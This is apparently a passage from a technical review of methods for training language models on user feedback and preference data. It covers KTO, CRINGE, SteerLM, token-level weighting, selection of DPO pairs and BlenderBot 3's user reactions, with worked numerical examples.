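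A second experiment used Reddit comments, with a reward that summed five automatic scores, including two from DialogRPT, the system trained on Reddit feedback. The best variant of A-LoL scored 3.28 after training on upvoted replies and 3.18 after training on downvoted ones, up from 2.93 and 2.87. A-LoL had dropped 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones. This suggests that even heavily downvoted comments contained usable material, at least as measured by the automatic scores, which were used both to select the data and to evaluate the results.

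### Quality tags instead of weights

Developers can also add a tag for each reply's quality to the context and train on all the replies with equal weight. The model learns what good and bad replies look like, and at run time the developers always supply the tag for good replies.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, do this in a loop:

1. The model writes replies, and a reward function scores them.
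2. The researchers sort all the replies by score and divide them into equal groups, usually five, each with its own tag.
3. They train the model to reproduce each reply given its context and tag, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.
4. The model writes new replies with the top tag, which join the pool.

Tagging is closely related to weighting. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned the tagged data perfectly gives replies with the probability

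P(y | x, tag) ∝ P(y | x) × P(tag | x, y)

With the top tag, the model learns to imitate the same distribution of replies as it would if a filter kept only the top fifth. Any benefit of tags over filtering must therefore come from what the model learns from the other four fifths, such as vocabulary, facts or the difference between good and bad replies. Quark also sorts replies to all prompts together, so a tag may partly reflect how easy the prompt was.

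Lu and colleagues used Quark to make GPT-2 less toxic when it continued a piece of text. The chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts fell from 52.0% to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO. Quark also changed the text's fluency less than PPO did. However, the same tool supplied the reward and measured toxicity, and human judges didn't confirm the advantage over PPO on these prompts. They rated each method's text less toxic than the other's in 12% of comparisons.

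SteerLM, a method from NVIDIA, uses several tags at once. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue that a single reward fixes values that users can't later change. A model trained on human ratings labels each reply for attributes such as helpfulness and humour, and the dialogue model trains with these labels in its prompt. In the version described in *HelpSteer* (2023), the labels run from 0 to 4. A user who wants a plain answer about rice could ask for a helpfulness of 4 and a humour of 0.

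NVIDIA reported that a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model scored 655.75 on an automatic chat benchmark, compared with 612.75 for a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with reinforcement learning. The models differed in more than their training method, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the tags themselves.

A model asked for a helpfulness of 4 may not produce it, and *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that the original SteerLM method doesn't check whether replies match the requested attributes. SteerLM 2.0 adds a step in which the model samples several replies and is trained towards the distribution given by Bayes' rule. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model on dialogue, while DPO stayed close. Researchers still use SteerLM as a baseline. *Steerable by Design* (2026), for example,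 trains a SteerLM-style model on 361,018 conversations for comparison.

### Unlikelihood and the CRINGE loss

Giving bad replies a negative weight in the ordinary loss is unstable, because the push against a bad token gets stronger as the token becomes rarer. Unlikelihood training replaces −log p with a loss that levels off. For each token of a bad reply, with probability p, the loss is

−log(1 − p)

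It falls to zero as p does. The probability taken from the bad token goes to all the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, whether or not they are any better.

Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, choose a specific replacement. For each bad token, they sample an alternative from the model's own most likely next tokens. If s⁻ is the model's raw score for the bad token (before it converts scores into probabilities) and s⁺ is that for the alternative, the loss is

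log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

This is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to two tokens. It lowers s⁻ and raises s⁺ by the same amount, and leaves the other scores unchanged. Good replies get the ordinary supervised loss, and a constant sets how much bad replies count.

Suppose a user gives reply D a thumbs-down. The four rice replies begin with "No", "Better", "That" and "Yes", and the model initially gives each word a probability of 25%. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes down the score of "Yes" as that word becomes less likely. It assumes that the other three words split the remaining probability equally and that "No" is the sampled alternative.

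| Probability of "Yes" | Negative weight of −1 | Unlikelihood | CRINGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

CRINGE depends on the model being able to produce a better alternative. If it samples "That" instead of "No", the thumbs-down makes the evasive reply C more likely. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a reasonably good model and haven't fully tested weaker ones.

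The researchers also repeated the training. After the first round, the model wrote new replies, a classifier trained on the original labels marked them as good or bad, and they were added to the data. The table gives the share of replies that a classifier considered safe or free of contradictions. For conversations in which users had marked each reply as good or bad, it gives the word overlap with human-written replies.

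| Training | Safe | No contradiction | Overlap, user-labelled conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

The 99.9% safety figure is probably too high, because the classifier that measured it had also labelled the model's replies for the second round. But CRINGE also scored better on a different safety tool. With the users' labels, which are closest to a real thumbs-down, CRINGE was only slightly better than unlikelihood, and the second round made no difference on average. Meta later used the CRINGE loss in its chatbot BlenderBot 3x.

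### KTO

KTO scores a whole reply instead of separate tokens, and needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each one. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Let r̂ = log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] measure how much more probable training has made the reply. The losses are

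thumbs-up: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r̂ − z₀)))

thumbs-down: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r̂)))

The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model has moved overall. The researchers calculate it by pairing prompts with replies to other prompts in the same batch. A reply counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than this estimate. The constants λ_D and λ_U set how much good and bad replies count, respectively.

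If u = β(r̂ − z₀), a thumbs-down pushes the reply's log-probability down with a strength of

λ_U × β × σ(u) × (1 − σ(u))

A thumbs-up pushes it up in the same way, with λ_D. Leaving out the constants, the strength of the push is 0.25 at u = 0 and 0.05 at u = ±3.

KTO handles wrong labels differently from DPO. Suppose the model has learned from many users to favour reply A, so that u = 3, and one user then gives A a thumbs-down by accident. KTO gives that label a weight of 0.05, while DPO would give a weight of 0.95 to a wrongly labelled pair with the same gap. But u is zero for every reply when training starts, so wrong labels initially have as much weight as right ones. KTO can also give too little weight to a correct label that contradicts what the model has learned from the rest of the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes over the data in that case.

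DPO and KTO also differ when users disagree. If 60% of users prefer A to D, DPO with β = 0.1 multiplies the original odds of A against D by (0.6 / 0.4)¹⁰, or about 58, so a model that originally wrote D 100 times as often as A would still write D more often. KTO keeps pushing the model towards A, the majority's choice. This is desirable for questions about food safety, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that it could disadvantage minorities when users disagree about values or taste.

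User feedback is often lopsided, and the constants can compensate. The recommended range is

1 ≤ (λ_D × number of good replies) / (λ_U × number of bad replies) ≤ 1.5

The feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted from chats had about 15 negative examples for each positive one. With λ_U = 1, the rule gives a λ_D between 15 and 22.5. Developers who mainly want to prevent harm may prefer to give bad replies more weight than the rule does.

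The main experiments split existing preference pairs and counted chosen replies as good and rejected ones as bad, so none of the labels came from people rating replies in a real product. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO after the researchers removed 90% of the good replies. In another test, human judges preferred KTO's replies to the reference replies 72.9% of the time, compared with 62.1% for DPO. Replacing DPO with KTO also raised one model's score on school mathematics from 40.0% to 53.5%, but lowered its score on questions in many languages from 36.5 to 31.2.

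The same researchers tested simple tags for good and bad replies, and found that DPO did as well as the tags or better at every model size. The difference was statistically significant only for models with at least 13 billion parameters. Developers can compare methods themselves with OpenRLHF, a training framework by Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) that includes KTO, tags and best-of-n selection.

### Weights for single tokens

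A thumbs-down applies to a whole reply, although often only a few words are wrong. CRINGE and KTO penalise "steaming hot" in reply D along with "Yes, it's fine". The user's next message may show where the mistake is, and a language model can often identify it from that message. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues use this ability to weight each token.

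They run the same model over its reply twice. The first time, it sees only the conversation up to that point. The second time, the prompt also contains the user's next message, o, with an instruction to use it as guidance. The weight of the i-th token is

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Training makes tokens with positive weights more probable and tokens with negative weights less probable. The model doesn't have to write a new reply, and the method uses no reward model. The researchers call this self-distillation because the model learns to answer as it would have if it had known the user's reaction.

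In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, using invented numbers, that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.90 to 0.95 and lowers the comma's from 0.60 to 0.02. The weights are then 0.05 for "YES" and −3.4 for the comma. Training barely changes the probability of "YES" but discourages the model from continuing after it. A thumbs-down under KTO would have made the whole reply less likely, including the correct "YES".

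If the next message is unrelated to the reply, the weights are close to zero. The researchers show this with a user who receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4. This matters because most follow-up messages in WildChat are new requests, which other methods have to recognise and remove.

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that contain signs of feedback. Dropping the 6,000 conversations with no follow-up message left 14,000, which yielded about 50,000 replies with a user reaction.

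| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B before | After | Qwen3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and code) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

Only the smaller model's score for mathematics and code clearly fell. Two Olmo models improved slightly or stayed the same. When the researchers used 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, the larger Qwen model gained less on chat (50.7) and fell from 14.0 to 13.4 on mathematics and code, so choosing conversations with feedback was still worthwhile.

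Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same WildFeedback replies cut the smaller model's AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. This baseline was easy to beat because older models had written the replies, which users were often unhappy with. A comparison with KTO or a reward-based filter on the same conversations would be a stronger test of whether token weights work better than reply weights. The method should work best on replies from the model being trained, but these came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers couldn't correct for this difference because those models' token probabilities weren't available.

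In a separate test, the model learned the preferences of individual simulated users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers for beginners, its replies beat the original model's more than 85% of the time. The judge was another language model, instructed to consider style and ignore factual accuracy. The researchers warn that the method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe replies.

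They offer a theoretical argument that the weights reflect what the user wants. It assumes that users choose their next message o with a probability proportional to p(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)), where r is a hidden reward, and that the model uses the message exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes. Under these assumptions, the log-ratio for the whole reply, averaged over possible next messages, is

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

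The researchers describe the assumptions as idealised. Even if they hold, Z doesn't cancel when comparing two replies, unlike in DPO, because here it depends on the reply as well as the context. Suppose reply A has a reward of 2 whatever the user writes next. Then Z = e² and the expression is 2 − 2 = 0. If reply D always has a reward of −1, the result is also 0. In this case, the average weight can't distinguish the best reply from the worst. The case for the method therefore rests on the benchmark results.

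## Choosing which preference pairs to train on

KTO and the CRINGE loss can use a bad reply on its own, while DPO needs each bad reply paired with a better reply to the same context. Public datasets contain tens or hundreds of thousands of such pairs. Several research groups report that training on a tenth to two thirds of the pairs gives a better model than training on all of them, but they disagree about which pairs to keep.

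### What the gap between two replies measures

Most selection rules look at the gap between the scores of the chosen and the rejected reply. A separate reward model gives the outside gap, r(y⁺) − r(y⁻). The implicit gap uses DPO's implicit rewards instead, and measures how strongly training has moved a policy towards the chosen reply:

u = r̂(y⁺) − r̂(y⁻)

DPO's gradient increases u, the implicit reward margin between the chosen and rejected responses, with a weight of 1 − σ(u). This weight is 0.5 at u = 0 and approaches 1 when the policy ranks the pair wrongly by a wide margin. In that case, either the policy has a lot to learn from the pair or the label is wrong, and DPO gives the pair the same weight either way.

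Suppose the true gap between two replies is g, so that a share σ(g) of judges prefers the first one. Averaged over the judges, the push on u is

σ(g) × (1 − σ(u)) − (1 − σ(g)) × σ(u) = σ(g) − σ(u)

When training starts, u is 0 for every pair. A pair with a true gap of 3 has an average push of 0.45, and one judge in twenty mislabels it. A pair with a true gap of 0.2 has an average push of 0.05, but each label still pulls with a weight of 0.5, so a single label on such a pair is mostly noise. Once the policy reaches u = 3 on the first pair, it has nothing left to learn from that pair. If the policy has u = −1 on the second pair, the average push there is 0.28. Pairs with large gaps therefore have reliable labels but soon stop being useful for training, while pairs with small gaps are worth including only if they are labeled correctly and the policy prefers the worse response.

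In its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic left out the comparisons in which annotators had expressed the weakest preferences, as a precaution. Current practice is harder to establish. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found few details about how developers filter their data.

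### Keeping the smallest gaps

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap, because DPO gives those pairs more weight. They measure the gap with a preference-trained Llama 3 model, using its earlier version as the reference. They then train a different model on the selected pairs.

The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. On four datasets of 61,000 to 385,000 pairs, training on the selected pairs gave win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than training on a random 10%. Compared with training on all the pairs, the results ranged from a tie to a gain of 2.4 points. On one dataset, selection and training together took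 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full data.

Qi and colleagues also trained reward models on the selected pairs. With the Skywork dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 75.9%, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth of the data and 78.1% for all of it. On the reasoning questions, accuracy was 61.4% with the selected pairs and 83.5% with the full data. A random tenth scored 63.4% on those questions, so the loss came mainly from the small size of the subset.

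The gradient argument fits this procedure poorly. The model being trained starts with u = 0 on every pair, so all the initial weights are equal. A small gap shows only that the pair was hard for a different model. The argument also assumes that gaps aren't negative, but the procedure sorts by signed value, so the pairs that the selecting model ranks wrongly come first. If a tenth of a dataset has negative gaps, the rule selects only those pairs.

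### Keeping the largest gaps

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, make the opposite choice and select pairs with large reward gaps. They argue that label errors make preferences look weaker than they are. For example, if 90% of judges prefer a reply but a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, only 74% of the labels favour it, and the fitted gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0. Training on pairs with large gaps pushes the estimate back up.

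Their rule, BeeS, combines both kinds of gap. A reward model supplies the outside gap. For the implicit gap, the researchers train a small model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. They convert each gap m to a number between 0 and 1,

p = (m − L) / (U − L)

treating any gap outside the limits L and U as equal to the nearer limit. Then they combine the two numbers:

P = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

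A low number from either source lowers the combined score. The table applies this rule and the small-gap rule to five invented pairs of replies to the rice question, with L = −2, U = 4 and β = 1. The outside gaps come from the earlier rewards (2, 1, 0 and −1), and the implicit rewards are 1.5 for A, 2 for B, −0.5 for C and −1 for D. In pair 5, an annotator clicked the wrong button.

| Pair | Label | Outside gap | Implicit gap | DPO weight | Combined score |
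|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A over D | 3 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 2 | A over B | 1 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 3 | B over C | 1 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| 4 | C over D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 5 | D over A | −3 | −2.5 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

If each rule keeps two pairs, the small-gap rule selects pairs 5 and 2, and the combined margin selects pairs 1 and 3. The combined margin therefore excludes pair 5, which is mislabelled and would train the model to recommend eating the rice. But it also excludes pair 2, which is correctly labelled and useful for training because this policy favours the short warning over the one that explains the danger.

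Deng and colleagues tested several selection rules by choosing 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets and training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on them. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with reference answers, and the table shows how often the model's answers won.

| Pairs chosen | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest outside gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
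| Largest implicit gap | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gap near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit gap | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Largest combined margin | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Each gap used alone failed to beat random selection on one dataset, while the combined margin was the best or nearly the best on all three. Training on pairs with the most negative implicit gaps hurt the model most, and the small-gap rule would select these pairs first. The training loss fell about as fast on them as on pairs with large positive gaps, so a model learns bad preferences about as easily as good ones.

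Large gaps can also cause problems when β is very small. With β = 0.01, models trained on 6,000 large-gap pairs sometimes produced strings of junk, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. The log-probability of the chosen replies under a Mistral model dropped from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected replies fell further. A lower learning rate or a single pass over the data prevented this.

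### Dropping pairs that are too hard for the model

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some correctly labelled pairs exceed what a model of a given size can learn. Their method, Selective DPO, works as follows:

1. Split the dataset into two random halves and train a model with DPO on each.
2. Use each model to compute the DPO loss on the half that it hasn't seen.
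3. Repeat this with two more random splits and average the three losses for every pair.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss and train on them from easy to hard.

This loss is −log σ(u), so the easiest pairs are those with the largest implicit gaps. In the example above, pairs 1 and 3 each have a loss of 0.08, and pair 5 has a loss of 2.58. Unlike BeeS, the method uses no outside reward model. It scores pairs with copies of the model that the developers want to train.

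Gao and colleagues found that models learned the pairs in much the same order from run to run, even with different training data. Most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs, since shuffling the easy ones gave similar results. The best share of the data to keep grew with model size, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. These figures are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model, on a dataset of about 7,000 pairs.

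To check whether the hard pairs were mislabelled, the researchers reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. This didn't help, so they concluded that label noise wasn't the main cause. But the result is compatible with many errors, because if 30% of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would make 70% wrong.

Training Mistral 7B on only the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised its length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% and its uncorrected win rate from 12.5% to 28.9%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer replies.

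### Agreement between criteria

Judging the same pair on several criteria gives a third kind of evidence about its label. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from pairs that annotators have compared on a single criterion, such as honesty or helpfulness. They train a small reward model for each criterion, with a correction for length, and score each pair with the models for the other criteria. For each model, they take the gap between the scores (the preferred reply's minus the other's) and scale it to between −1 and 1. They then add the gaps and keep the pairs with the highest totals. For example, if an annotator preferred a reply for its helpfulness, and the models for three other criteria give gaps of 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2, the total is 1.2.

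The researchers kept 30% of UltraFeedback and 50% of HelpSteer, a smaller dataset. They also made versions of UltraFeedback with more conflicts between criteria. When conflicts rose from 10% to 30% of the pairs, the win rate of a Llama model trained on every pair fell from 21.1% to 16.4%. With selection, the win rate fell only from 26.1% to 24.7%. Training on the pairs with the lowest totals made the model worse than it had been before preference training.

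The method also worked on private data from Taobao Live, a shopping service. On a scale where 1 means no change from the starting model, training on the half of the pairs it selected scored 1.53, compared with 1.32 for a random half and 1.33 for all the pairs.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues treat conflicts between criteria as faults in the data rather than real trade-offs. That is reasonable when one careless label contradicts three others. But if someone asks for an opinion on a bad business plan, the more honest reply may well be the less encouraging one, and their rule would tend to drop such pairs.

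### Influence on held-out pairs

The DPO weight measures how hard a pair pulls on the model but ignores the direction of the pull. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, take direction into account by comparing each pair with a separate validation set:

influence = (gradient of the validation loss) · (gradient of the pair's loss)

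A pair's influence is positive if a small training step on it would also reduce the validation loss. For DPO, the influence includes the factor 1 − σ(u), multiplied by a term that can be positive or negative.

The researchers computed this for 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, using two small models, and continued training them on the lowest, middle or highest third. The loss on test pairs rose with the lowest third. With the highest third, it fell at first and then rose, which they attribute to overfitting on a small part of the data. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily. Their explanation is that the validation labels are also imperfect, so a pair that matches them extremely well isn't necessarily good.

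Computing the influence of 5,000 pairs took about 10 hours with a 1-billion-parameter model. Computing two substitutes took 5 minutes in total. The first is the implicit gap, and the second is the difference between the pair's loss under the current model and its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. The final rule keeps the pairs in the middle range of both measures, which made up 52% to 64% of the data. In the rice example, the middle range of the implicit gap contains pairs 2 and 4, so selecting with this rule could keep the lesson that is lost when selecting by the combined margin.

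Influence increased with the implicit gap (a correlation of 0.67 in one model). Pairs with small or negative gaps have larger DPO weights, but they were less likely to push the model in a useful direction. This is evidence against choosing pairs by gradient size.

The value of a pair also depended on the model. The selections for different Pythia models overlapped more than those for models from different families. Choosing pairs by GPT-4's scores, which are the same for every model, raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against its starting version from 78.4% to 81.1% but did not improve Qwen3 8B's. Even when trained only on the pairs that the rule rejected, Llama beat its starting version in 61% of comparisons and Qwen did so in 58%.

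### Why the findings conflict

All five groups trained Llama models with about 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. The first four rows give length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The last row gives win rates against the model's starting version, so its figures are much higher.

| Rule | Share kept | Selected pairs | Random pairs, same number | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small implicit gap (Qi and colleagues) | 10% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
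| Large combined margin (Deng and colleagues) | 10% | 19.5% | 12.3% | 17.3% |
| Easy for the model (Gao and colleagues) | 50% | 24.9% | – | 18.2% |
| Agreement between criteria (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) | 30% | 26.1% | 19.6% | 21.1% |
| Middle influence (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 64% | 87.1% | 75.9% | 78.4% |

Results can be compared fairly only within a row, because the groups used different starting models and training settings. The small-gap rule has the smallest advantage over random pairs. Its result is also the hardest to explain, because it selects pairs similar to those that ruined the model in the tests by Deng and colleagues.

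The two studies measured the gap with different models, which may explain some of this. Deng and colleagues used a model trained on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset, so a negative gap means that a pair contradicts the dataset's general trend. Qi and colleagues used a model that had been through several rounds of preference training elsewhere, so a negative gap may mean only that the model's learned preferences differ from the annotators'. Outside and implicit gaps barely correlate in any of the datasets that Deng and colleagues examined, so two rules based on "large gaps" can select very different pairs.

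Label noise also matters. Hard pairs did more harm in UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than in the cleaner dataset Gao and colleagues also used. The studies also kept different shares of the pairs. Qi and colleagues report that their rule beats Selective DPO, but they kept 10% of the pairs under both rules, and Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping too few leaves only the simplest examples. A larger model could presumably use more of the hard pairs.

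Easy pairs, in which one reply scores much higher than the other, may look more useful on some benchmarks than on others. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) split UltraFeedback into three parts by how far apart the two replies scored. Training on the pairs with the largest gaps gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2, and training on those with the smallest gave the worst. But the paper argues for keeping the small-gap pairs and training on them differently. It cites earlier work in which removing hard pairs lowered scores on tests of trustworthiness, possibly because a false statement in an otherwise good answer changes its overall score very little.

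*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) classes Selective DPO and the criteria-agreement rule as methods that account for how well a model learns new preferences. It proposes a rule that also accounts for how well the model keeps its existing abilities.

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to separate hard pairs from mislabelled ones. Several people could relabel a few thousand pairs with small or negative gaps, sorting them into pairs with confirmed labels, pairs with wrong labels, and pairs on which people disagree. Researchers could then train models of two or three sizes on equal numbers of pairs from each group, along with easy pairs and random ones, and test them on factual accuracy as well as chat. If the confirmed hard pairs helped more than the easy ones, selecting pairs with small gaps would be the right approach and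 would only need a better way to remove errors. If the hard pairs did harm even with correct labels, but less harm in larger models, that would support Gao and colleagues.

### Pairs from the policy and pairs from other models

Most of the replies in these datasets come from other models or from people. Developers can instead sample both replies from the model being trained and use a reward model to rank them. These pairs are called on-policy, and pairs from other sources are called off-policy. An off-policy pair may train the model to avoid a mistake it would never make.

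*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of data for three models. The same reward model labelled all the pairs, so differences in labelling don't explain the results. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Before | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
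| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama 3 Instruct, which had already been through extensive training, gained three times as much from pairs of its own replies (on-policy) as from pairs of other models' replies (off-policy). Zephyr, which had only been through supervised fine-tuning, gained more from off-policy pairs. But once Zephyr had been trained on off-policy pairs, a second round with on-policy pairs raised its score from 20.8% to 33.3%, while a second round with more off-policy pairs raised it only to 23.8%.

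Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model first needs varied replies to learn what people prefer, and later needs good replies close to its own. A model that answers the rice question only with C or D can learn from pairs of its own replies that evasion is better than dangerous advice, but it needs another model's reply to learn about the toxin. The three models differ in size and training history, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

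The experiments by Deng and colleagues support the same conclusion. Besides the original UltraFeedback, they used a version with replies written by Llama 3 8B Instruct. Training that model on a random tenth of the new pairs gave a win rate of 31.5%, compared with 22.7% for a random tenth of the original ones. Even the best selection from the original pairs reached only 30.0%. A Llama 3 model with less training, which hadn't written the new replies, gained nothing from the switch (11.6% against 12.3%). So for the Instruct model, the source of the replies mattered more than the selection rule, although selecting from the new pairs still raised the win rate to 36.4%.

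### WPO

Sampling new replies takes computation, and somebody or something has to label them. *WPO* (2024) describes weighted preference optimization, which tries to get part of the benefit from an existing dataset. It multiplies the DPO loss of each pair by a weight that is larger when the current policy is likely to write the two replies:

w = π(y⁺ | x)^(1/n⁺) × π(y⁻ | x)^(1/n⁻)

n⁺ and n⁻ are the lengths of the replies in tokens. Each factor is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in one reply. A three-token reply with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a factor of 0.71, and if the other reply's factor is 0.4, the pair's weight is 0.28. Without the exponents, a 200-token reply with a probability of 0.7 per token would have a factor of about 10⁻³¹. The method also adjusts the weights for differences in the policy's confidence, and treats the weights as constants when it computes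 the gradient.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this weight a reasonable heuristic but not a proper correction, which would need an importance ratio like the one in A-LoL. WPO leaves out the ratio's denominator, the probability of the reply under the model that wrote it. Leaving it out is correct only if that model wrote every possible reply equally often. Suppose that model and the current policy both give one reply half of the time and another 1% of the time. The ratio is 1 for both replies, since the data already contains them in the right proportions, but WPO would give the rarer one less weight.

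*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out that WPO changes how much each pair counts but keeps DPO's objective, so the probability of the chosen reply can still fall during training.

In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, WPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.4% with Mistral 7B, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO and 27.1% for Selective DPO. With Llama 3 8B, the rates were 23.1% for WPO, 18.2% for DPO and 24.9% for Selective DPO. The researchers took the DPO figures from an earlier paper but ran WPO on Llama themselves with a tuned learning rate, so some of WPO's lead over DPO on that model may come from the tuning.

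### Choosing pairs before labelling them

Developers who sample new replies can choose which ones to compare. Ten replies to one prompt make 45 possible pairs, and human labels cost far more than extra replies. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as an experimental design problem and calculates how often to draw each possible pair for labelling, given that DPO will train on the labelled pairs.

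BeeS can also filter new pairs after a reward model has labelled them. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO. In each round, the model answered 20,000 prompts, and they kept 5,000 of the resulting pairs. The final win rates were 2 to 4 points higher than when they trained on all 20,000. Many of the discarded pairs had small margins and came from poor prompts.

Results are less encouraging for active selection, which looks for the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared it with random choice in DPO on newly sampled replies, using several models, datasets, LLM judges and random seeds, and found random choice hard to beat.

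## Mistaken and hostile feedback

The dispute about hard pairs depends partly on how many of their labels are wrong, and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down may also be wrong. Some users press the wrong button or judge carelessly, and a few try to mislead the developers. *RE-PO* names two other causes, inconsistent instructions and differences in expertise. The main public evidence comes from Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), Meta's researchers had crowdworkers check its users' reactions.

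### What BlenderBot 3's users marked

The data covers 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first three and a half months online. Users could give any reply a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs-down. 31% of users reacted at least once, but only about 4% of the replies received a reaction. Three crowdworkers then judged each reply in a sample, and their majority judgment was used.

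| User's reaction | Replies | Good, according to crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-up | 51,338 | 89.7% |
| Thumbs-down: nonsensical | 26,747 | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down: off topic | 21,584 | 38.4% |
| Thumbs-down: other reason | 5,195 | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down: inappropriate | 2,272 | 45.8% |

At these rates, 10,000 replies include 187 with a thumbs-up, of which 168 are good. Training only on those 187 raises the share of good replies 7 points above that of replies without feedback, but discards about 98% of the material. Dropping only the 203 disliked replies removes 99 that the crowdworkers would call good along with 104 bad ones, so the share of good replies rises only from 82.0% to 82.6%. Of the bad replies, 93% drew no reaction, so no filter based on the buttons alone can find them.

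Crowdworkers make mistakes too. If their majority verdict is wrong at random in a share e of cases, the true share of good replies is

(observed share − e) / (1 − 2e)

With e = 5%, the figure for unmarked replies becomes 86.1% and that for liked replies 94.1%, so the gap grows from 7 points to 8. The figure for disliked replies stays at about 49%, so random errors by crowdworkers can't explain why so many disliked replies look good to them. A more likely reason is that the two groups judge different things. A crowdworker has to guess what the user meant to ask, which the user already knows when marking a reply as off topic.

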